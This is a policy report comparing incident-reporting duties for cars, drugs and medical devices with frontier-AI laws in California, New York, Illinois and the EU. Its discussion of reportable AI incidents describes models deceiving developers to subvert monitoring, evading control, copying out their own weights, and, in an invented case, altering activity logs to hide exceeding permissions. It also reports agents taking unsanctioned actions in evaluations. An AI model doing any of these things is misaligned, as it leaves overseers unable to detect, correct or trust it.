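# Mandatory Safety Reporting and Penalties for Concealment: Cars, Medical Products and Frontier AI

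## Reporting duties for cars, medical products and AI models

Safety reporting laws require companies to tell a public authority about dangers in their own products. In the United States, vehicle makers report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and makers of drugs and medical devices report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More recently, legislators in the European Union, California and New York have written similar duties for the companies that train the most capable AI models. All these laws are hard to enforce because the company that must report a danger is often the only party that knows about it. Much of their detail, including filing deadlines, fines and record-keeping rules, exists to address this problem.

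### The elements of a reporting duty

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to send specified safety information to a named authority, the addressee, within a set timeframe after a trigger. The trigger can be an event or finding, such as a death that a customer's family blames on a faulty brake, or a calendar date, as in some laws that require companies to file every quarter whether or not anything has gone wrong. The consequence for filing late, filing false information or not filing is usually a fine.

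A statute can require reporting but lack one of these elements for some of the companies it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), requires every "frontier developer" to report critical safety incidents, the Act's term for a short list of grave events involving a frontier model. Its civil penalties, however, apply only to "large" frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the Act sets no fine for it.

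Non-binding duties are also common elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of those provisions were in binding law.

A duty to report is separate from a duty to recall, although the two often arise together. Under US vehicle law, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it bears on safety must notify NHTSA and remedy the defect. Manufacturers also send NHTSA data on claims and complaints before anyone has concluded that a defect exists, and these filings do not commit them to a recall.

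SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" on their websites, describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This framework is not a report in the sense used here, because it is written for the public and mostly describes how the company intends to behave. An incident report goes to one office and describes something that has already happened. Developers may redact trade secrets or security details from their published documents, whereas California exempts incident reports from its public records law entirely.

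With voluntary disclosure, the company chooses what to tell, when and to whom. SB 53 leaves some room for this by encouraging, but not requiring, developers to report incidents with foundation models that fall below the frontier threshold. (A foundation model is trained on broad data for many different tasks.) The legislature thought encouragement was not enough for models above the threshold. It acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislature later adopted the same finding almost word for word.

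### Ford, Firestone and the TREAD Act

Regulators rely on companies' own information because companies receive most of the evidence. Customers with a failed product complain to the manufacturer, claim on the warranty or sue, and far fewer write to a government agency. The tyre failures that led to the US vehicle-reporting law of 2000 show how much more a manufacturer can know than its regulator.

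On 9 August 2000 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone announced a recall of ATX, ATX II and Wilderness AT tyres, whose tread could separate suddenly. Many were on Ford Explorers, sport utility vehicles that could roll over when the driver lost control. The recall covered 14.4 million tyres, and Firestone estimated that 6.5 million of them were still on the road. By September 2001 NHTSA had linked 192 deaths and more than 500 injuries to the failures, according to Money Digest's later retrospective, *One Of The Largest Tire Recalls In Recent History*.

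Between March 1990 and February 2000, NHTSA's complaint database received about 46 complaints about these tyres, according to the agency's account in the Federal Register (2001), the US government's official journal. At about the end of that period, Firestone's files held 193 personal injury claims and 2,288 property damage claims, and the company was a defendant in 66 lawsuits. That is more than fifty claims for every complaint NHTSA had received, though some claims may have arisen from the same accident. NHTSA learned of these claims only after it opened an investigation in May 2000.

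In August 1999, Ford offered to replace Wilderness tyres on certain vehicles in the Persian Gulf region because tread separation there could cause "a loss of vehicle control". It made similar offers in Malaysia and Thailand in February 2000 and in Venezuela that May. Firestone knew about all three offers, but neither company told NHTSA about them.

According to NHTSA, the companies broke no reporting rule by not disclosing these facts. Manufacturers had to send the agency copies of what they told dealers and owners about defects, but only for actions within the United States. Firestone had to produce its claims data only if NHTSA specifically requested it, and NHTSA had little reason to ask because it had received only 46 complaints over ten years.

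More data might not have been enough, though, because a reporting duty does not ensure that a regulator acts on the warnings it receives. The insurer State Farm sent NHTSA some limited information about claims in July 1998, but the agency did not open an initial evaluation until March 2000, after a Houston television station had broadcast a programme on the failures and new complaints had begun to arrive.

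Congress nevertheless concluded that the information had been missing. A House committee called the data available to NHTSA "insufficient" and said the agency had lacked the internal claims data and information about the foreign replacements. The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act became law on 1 November 2000, less than three months after the recall. It instructed NHTSA to require "early warning" reports from manufacturers, including claims for deaths and serious injuries. It also extended reporting to events abroad involving products identical or substantially similar to those sold in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Firestone Tire Recall* notes that the Act was also meant to strengthen civil and criminal penalties. NHTSA expected that manufacturers might also get better at noticing problems in the data themselves if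 they had to compile it.

The AI laws are based on much the same reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement SB 53, starts from the fact that frontier AI companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. The law therefore relies on them to manage risk and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check that evidence.

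The imbalance is probably greater than it was with tyres, because a failed tyre leaves a wreck on a public road, while a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it may leave traces only on that company's servers. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, but California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

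### The regimes and their scope

NHTSA implemented the TREAD Act through its rule *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), which took effect on 9 August 2002. The first reporting quarter began on 1 April 2003. The rule requires larger vehicle makers, and all makers of tyres and child seats, to file the full set of early warning data, with some differences by product. Smaller vehicle makers and other equipment makers report incidents involving deaths and otherwise send only copies of recall notices and similar communications. In 2002 the threshold for larger vehicle makers was 500 vehicles a year in a category. NHTSA raised it in 2009 to 5,000 for light vehicles, motorcycles and trailers.

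The FDA's rules are older. Congress gave the agency power to demand reports on medical devices in 1976, and the first device-reporting rule took effect in December 1984 for manufacturers and importers. A 1990 statute extended reporting to hospitals, nursing homes and other "user facilities" from 1991. A user facility reports a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, which must then judge whether to file its own report with the FDA. The duty to report on prescription drugs goes back to the drug amendments of 1962, and the main current regulation dates from 1985. This duty falls mainly on the company that holds the FDA's approval for the drug, but manufacturers, packers and distributors named on the label share part of it.

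SB 53 grew out of a report by a working group that advised California's governor on frontier models. He signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The duty can therefore apply before the model is finished. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

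Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company falls within them.

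Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk reported. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced that version's main article, so commentary from 2025 describes a text that never took effect. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

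The new text copies California's definitions of frontier developer and large frontier developer and, like California's law, fines only large frontier developers for failing to report. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office and pay a share of its running costs, so New York, unlike California, will have a list of the companies it should expect reports from.

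Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes a similar approach. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in both Illinois and New York.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes a separate tier of obligations on general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Since 2 August 2025, providers of such models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no revenue test for this tier. The European duty can therefore reach developers that neither California nor New York covers. Schwab and colleagues also relay the view of the policy writer Anton Leicht that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Act's wide scope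 may therefore not give it a strong effect.

### Federal law and the equivalence clause

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute required developers of frontier AI models, as such, to report safety incidents. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". Older duties still apply to products that contain AI. The maker of a medical device, for example, must file device reports with the FDA whether or not the device runs a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for government access to frontier models before their release, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes that arrangement as voluntary.

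Several bills would change this, but they would send incident reports to different agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would send them to the Department of Homeland Security. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would send them to the Secretary of Commerce. In his announcement, in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Moran complained that the country had had "no clear and formal mechanism" for learning of such incidents.

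As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, among other fields. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

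A federal law of that kind would displace state law without the states' consent, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Act also lets California choose to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the designated standard declares this to the Office. It then complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates the Act if it fails to meet it. The federal standard applies to the developer in this way until the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation, which the Office must do if the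 conditions for designation are no longer met.

Federal guidance normally binds nobody. But because California's clause includes guidance documents, a developer that opted into designated guidance would be answerable to the state's Attorney General for departing from it, at least if the developer is large enough for the penalty clause to apply. The federal standard need not require any report to California, so the Office could not learn about incidents it exists to review. New York's version of the clause prevents this by requiring a developer that follows a designated federal standard to send the New York office copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sends them to the federal authorities.

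None of this has much practical effect until there is a suitable federal standard, and not every pending bill would supply one. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. California's duty extends to models in internal use, so the Office would struggle to call the two equivalent. Moran's bill looks like a better candidate because it lists a broader set of events and sets a shorter deadline than California's law. That deadline is still longer than New York's, so the bill might meet California's test but not New York's.

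Addressees, coverage and start dates compare as follows.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Companies covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA early warning rule | NHTSA | Vehicle and equipment makers; the full data set only from larger vehicle makers and all tyre and child-seat makers | Effective 9 August 2002; first reporting quarter from 1 April 2003 |
| FDA device reporting | FDA; for user facilities also, or only, the manufacturer | Manufacturers, importers and user facilities | December 1984; user facilities from 1991 |
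| FDA drug reporting | FDA | Holders of drug approvals; in part, other companies on the label | Statute of 1962; main regulation from 1985 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers; fines for large ones only | 1 January 2026 |
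| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York; fines for failing to report for large ones only | 1 January 2027 |

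## What has to be reported

Firestone would have had to notify NHTSA only once it concluded that its tyres had a safety defect, no matter how many claims it had received. The information a regulator receives therefore depends largely on how the law defines the trigger for reporting.

Legislators have used four kinds of trigger for safety reports. The simplest is harm that has already occurred, such as a death. The second is a malfunction that hurt nobody but could hurt someone if it happened again. The third is the company's finding, from any evidence, that its product is defective. The fourth is a fixed date, on which the company must send raw data, such as complaint counts, for the regulator to search for patterns.

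These triggers give companies different amounts of discretion. A company can rarely dispute that someone died, though it can dispute the cause. Under a malfunction rule, it has to predict what would happen if the malfunction occurred again. Rules based on a company's findings leave it the most discretion, because a company that avoids reaching a conclusion may claim it had nothing to report. Requiring raw data leaves the least discretion, but the regulator then has to do most of the analysis.

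### Cars, devices and drugs

Part 573 of NHTSA's regulations, its rule on defect notices, requires a manufacturer to report each defect that it or the agency determines to be related to motor vehicle safety, and each failure to meet a federal safety standard. This applies even if nobody has been hurt. The underlying statute defines safety in terms of "unreasonable risk", so a manufacturer that finds a leaking brake hose in one car in ten thousand still has to judge whether the leak is a safety matter. The rule covers only products that have left the manufacturer's direct control, so a company can fix a flaw found on the assembly line without reporting it.

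The early warning rule, part 579, requires makers to report raw data. Each quarter, larger makers of light vehicles must list every incident in the United States in which someone was killed or injured, according to a claim or notice they have received. A notice need only allege that a possible defect caused the harm, so makers must list the incident even if they think the allegation is baseless. They must also list claims for deaths abroad in the same or similar vehicles, and count property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports by model, model year and component. Field reports are written accounts of problems from dealers, fleet operators or the maker's own staff. A steep rise in warranty claims for one model's steering parts, for example, may reveal a defect that nobody at the company has yet acknowledged.

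The FDA's device rule, part 803, covers both harm and malfunctions. A manufacturer must report when information reasonably suggests that one of its marketed devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction, meaning a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended, if a recurrence "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury". For example, it must report an infusion pump that stops without sounding its alarm, even if a nurse notices before the patient is harmed. Once a type of malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again. The presumption lapses after two years without another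 such case, or earlier if the manufacturer can show that the likelihood is remote.

A company with a prescription drug on the market must send the FDA an urgent report of each adverse experience that is both "serious" and "unexpected". Serious outcomes include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An experience is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected. Known side effects and minor ones go into periodic reports, which the company files quarterly for three years after approval and then annually.

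The FDA also requires reports on drugs it has not yet approved. A company running a clinical trial must report suspected reactions among participants that are both serious and unexpected. It must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to humans, such as evidence that the drug causes cancer, even if no one in the trial has fallen ill.

None of these harm-based rules requires the company to establish the cause before it reports. It is enough that a device "may have" contributed to the harm, and user error does not exempt an event. An adverse drug experience counts whether or not anyone considers the drug responsible. Regulators have good reason to set the standard of proof this low, because the link between a product and an injury often becomes visible only when they combine many doubtful cases.

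### California's four categories

California's SB 53 defines four categories of critical safety incident, two of which refer to its definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

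| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes, but damage to property can be enough |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

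Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the Act's categories for weights and loss of control, one injury is enough, and it need not be serious. However, the Act uses "results in" for weights and "causing" for loss of control, which are stricter causal terms than the FDA's "may have caused or contributed". The Act does not define "loss of control".

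The deception category excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers often test whether a model will lie, and without this exclusion every test in which a model lied might become an incident. The exclusion does not cover all testing, however. If a model unexpectedly disables the monitoring software during a test of its hacking skill, the incident may be reportable, because the test was not designed to elicit that deception.

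Because the categories specify how harm comes about as well as how bad it is, some grave events do not clearly fit any of them. Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model to make a chemical weapon and kills 40 people. Nobody stole the weights, and the developer neither lost control of the model nor was deceived by it. The death toll is also below the Act's threshold for a catastrophe. California's Office of Emergency Services might argue that an attack capable of killing hundreds was the materialisation of a catastrophic risk even though it killed fewer. The Act's wording neither confirms nor clearly excludes this reading.

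SB 53 also requires periodic reports, but only from large frontier developers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing, they must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers use their models for programming and research, often before anyone outside has access, so these summaries may cover risks that customers could not observe.

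AI developers' summaries resemble NHTSA's early warning reports in timing but not in content. A carmaker sends counts that it may not have interpreted, whereas an AI developer sends a summary of its own interpretation. If the developer has judged a model's risk to be low, the Office receives that judgement but not the test results or logs that might cast doubt on it. The duty covers "any assessment" but does not itself require the developer to carry one out. However, the developer's published framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and the Act requires the developer to comply with that framework.

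### How the categories were narrowed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered more incidents. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that the bill's author accepted "to address opposition concerns". One limited certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". The analysis does not name the categories, but they were presumably those for model weights and loss of control, since both now require an injury even though the events they describe can occur without one.

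Other amendments narrowed the duty less directly. The final bill merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and excluded risks from information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. It also dropped mandatory reporting for foundation models below the computing threshold. Amendments replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. Earlier amendments would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and to document their response, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That would have been close to a finding-based trigger, though the disclosure would have appeared in a published report, not in a separate notice to an agency.

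When the committee wrote its analysis in September 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the amended bill, and three other business associations wanted further changes. Anthropic, a developer that the bill would cover, supported it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had been in print for less than a week.

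The Department of Technology's annual review of the Act's definitions does not extend to the list of reportable incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's first version of the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had much broader triggers. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or one of several warning events. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in certain ways. The warning events were:

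- a model autonomously behaving in ways that no user had requested
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access to or "escape" of a model's weights
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

A warning event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) routinely do things that no user specifically requested, and people use other people's accounts without permission every day. This condition would have excluded most such events, but the developer would have had to decide which ones met it.

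The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced this list with California's four categories, almost word for word. Stolen weights now have to be reported only after someone has died or been injured, and a failure of controls is no longer reportable on its own. The amendment also added periodic summaries of risk from internal use. New York's version of this requirement is slightly stricter than California's because the state office must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one.

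The office may also be able to restore some of what the amendment removed. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the office has broad rulemaking power and may impose additional reporting or publication requirements. It might, for example, require developers to report all thefts of weights, though a developer might argue in court that the legislature had deliberately removed that requirement.

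Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law "closely tracks" the definitions and thresholds in California's law and New York's amended Act. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and must regularly send the agency summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The main innovation in Illinois is a mandatory independent audit, which may help an outsider find an incident but does not widen the definition of one.

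### The European definition

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
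- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In Europe, a single death is enough to require a report, whether the system contributed to it directly or indirectly. In the example of the chemical weapon that kills 40 people, the provider would probably have to report because the model indirectly led to the deaths. It would probably also have to report if a chatbot's replies contributed to one user's suicide, which would normally fall outside all four of California's categories.

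The European definition is narrower in another respect. Sidhu and colleagues note that it mainly covers harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses, whereas SB 53's deception category can cover an event that has hurt nobody. Breaches of fundamental rights obligations are a partial exception, because a company can commit one without causing a measurable injury. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the EU definition also excludes many harms that have occurred and that "any common-sense reading would consider serious".

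The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further on security. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help providers show that they comply with the Act. Signatories that provide systemic-risk models agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including theft of its weights and cases in which the model itself copies its weights out. Their serious incident reports to the AI Office also include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses, which do not need reports of their own. A provider that has not signed the Code still has to report serious incidents as the Act defines them.

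### Three invented cases

The laws treat the following three cases very differently. In the first, hackers copy the weights of a frontier model, and the developer finds no sign that anyone has been hurt. In the second, a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. In the third, a model that employees are using for routine programming alters its own activity logs to hide that it has exceeded its permissions.

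| Case | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, no injury | Not reportable | Reportable if the theft is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Probably not reportable | Reportable if the breach is serious |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Not reportable as an incident | Probably not reportable as an incident | Not reportable as an incident | Not reportable as an incident, but covered in a report before release |
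| Model deceives its developer in ordinary use | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable if it is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable without one of the listed harms | Not reportable unless it involves a serious security breach or listed harm |

Illinois should give the same answers as California, given how closely it follows California's definitions.

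If a person stole the model by copying its weights, the developer has no reportable property loss under SB 53. The Act's definition of property includes intangible property, and the weights may be worth more than $1 billion, but the loss counts only if it arises from an incident in which the model itself does one of the three listed things. A model that evades its developer's control and copies out its own weights might meet that condition. In Europe, the theft might be "serious harm to property", but the harm must also come from an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a break-in at a data centre is not obviously either.

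The theft becomes reportable if someone later uses the stolen weights to injure a person in California. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may never learn of the injury, because the stolen copy runs on someone else's computers. A reporting duty that depends on harm is particularly weak for theft, since the developer has good evidence of the theft itself but very little of how the weights are used afterwards.

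None of the frontier laws' incident definitions covers the pathogen case, in which the developer has learned something alarming about its own product but nothing has happened yet. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results in a public transparency report before or when it releases the model to others. If it keeps the model for internal use, the finding should appear in a quarterly summary, but only as far as it bears on a risk from that use. Signatories to the EU Code send the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time they place the model on the market.

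A carmaker would not have to report a flaw in a car that never left the factory either, but that car is harmless while it sits there, whereas a developer may already be using an unreleased model across the company. Drug trials are a closer match. People take the drug before it is for sale, so the FDA requires the sponsor to report laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to humans.

The altered logs meet most of California's deception test. The model used a deceptive technique against its developer, it did so to defeat monitoring, and no one had set up a test to provoke it. The developer must then decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that hiding a minor breach of permissions during routine work has little bearing on the risk of killing 50 people. A regulator could answer that a model that falsifies its logs undermines the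 monitoring that would reveal more dangerous behaviour. Both arguments are reasonable, and the developer decides first, usually without the regulator knowing about the episode.

The answer would also change if the model deceived a customer rather than the developer. SB 53's deception category covers deception "against the frontier developer", so it does not include a model that falsifies the logs of a hospital or bank using it, unless the model also deceives the developer. This limit is strange because customers give models access to systems the developer cannot monitor.

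### How low to set the threshold

The main argument for reporting precursors is that they are much more common than catastrophes. A regulator that receives only reports of catastrophes learns very little from a quiet period. Suppose catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−10*r*), which stays above 5 percent until *r* reaches about 0.3. Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with a rate of about one every three years. Precursors can show a change in risk much sooner, provided they share causes with catastrophes and companies report them consistently.

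Some precursors already appear to be frequent. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded, across ten evaluation runs, nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields monitor near misses to help detect danger, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

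In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) make a more limited case for acting before harm occurs. They argue that authorities should be told of an event immediately when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Their examples include help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights and loss of developer control. They compare these with smallpox, because countries must report even one case to the World Health Organization.

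They then applied criteria with such triggers to ten incidents, some with invented variations. Five met the threshold for international escalation, two led to a lower-level alert and three led to no response. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves had labelled a near miss. The test was small, the criteria were meant for coordination between governments, and the researchers were testing their own design. Still, the result suggests that adding a category for near misses does not guarantee that the criteria will catch them.

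Opponents of low thresholds reply that regulators will receive more reports than they can handle, most of them trivial. Automated monitors at AI companies already produce large numbers of alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the burden of checking them will grow as systems do. If companies can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much, they have reason to report anything doubtful. The few reports that matter may then get less attention than they would under a higher threshold.

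Low thresholds also cost companies money, mostly for finding and classifying events rather than writing reports. California's form for a critical safety incident requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A company that must report precursors would therefore need people to investigate complaints, software to scan logs and lawyers to decide which cases meet the definition.

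Vague definitions make this worse. In comments on a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) writes that four years after Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, there was still no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report. "Loss of control" may be at least as hard to define, since the institute also notes there are no agreed methods for evaluating it.

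Legislators can reduce the number of urgent reports without giving up the information. For drugs, the FDA does this by testing whether a reaction is "unexpected". For many devices, it lets manufacturers report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries instead of separately. Gomez and colleagues recommend the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms, as another precedent. Its measures of severity for a computing incident include whether it affects more than 10 percent of users or lasts longer than 24 hours, and firms must combine related incidents that share a root cause.

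Combining incidents matters for AI because some harms are small in each case but large in total. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The figure does not establish that the chatbot caused them, and a duty to report single events is a poor way to find out, because each conversation may look too minor to report. Gomez and colleagues propose that authorities instead look for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. NHTSA's early warning data already make this possible for cars. None of the AI laws requires developers to report comparable counts, and California's quarterly summaries do not supply them.

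Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must ensure that enough information reaches the government as it implements SB 53, and they list how to triage incident information among the choices the state has to make. These aims conflict less for some reporting triggers than for others. A duty to report every unrequested action by an AI agent could produce an unmanageable number of reports, but a duty to report the theft of a frontier model's weights almost certainly would not. Few companies hold such weights, and a confirmed theft is a discrete event that a developer would investigate anyway. The risk of too many reports is a good reason for California to have kept broad behavioural triggers out of SB 53, but a weak reason to make developers report a stolen model only after an injury.

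## When a company knows, and how long it then has

Once an event meets a law's definition, the company has a set time to report it. When that time starts often matters more than how long it lasts. A manufacturer that must report within five days of reaching a conclusion may take five years to reach it, so a thirty-day deadline that starts with the first credible complaint can lead to a much earlier report.

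### What starts the clock

NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), the text of part 573, sets the deadline for reporting a vehicle defect at five working days after the defect "has been determined to be safety related".

The FDA's device rule starts the reporting period sooner. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the government's online copy of the rule, gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report from the day it becomes aware of information, "from any source", that reasonably suggests a reportable event. A surgeon's letter can start that period, even if the manufacturer has not yet examined the device or decided whether the surgeon is right.

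SB 53, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident but does not define that word. Suppose a developer finds on 1 June that a model has falsified its logs, and concludes on 22 June that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The report is due on 16 June if discovering the incident means finding out what happened, but on 7 July if it means recognising that the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. The second reading would let the developer largely set its own deadline. When California courts decide how long someone has to sue over an injury, they generally treat the injured person as having discovered what a reasonable investigation would have revealed. The state's Attorney General could argue for the same reading of SB 53, though a court might read a law that imposes fines more narrowly.

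New York's wording leaves less room for delay. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer that already has the logs and the injury report therefore cannot gain time by putting off that determination.

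For companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice, the reporting deadline runs from the day they become aware of their model's involvement in an incident, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough, even without proof that the model caused it. But a company may read about a death in a newspaper long before it learns that the victim was using its model. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

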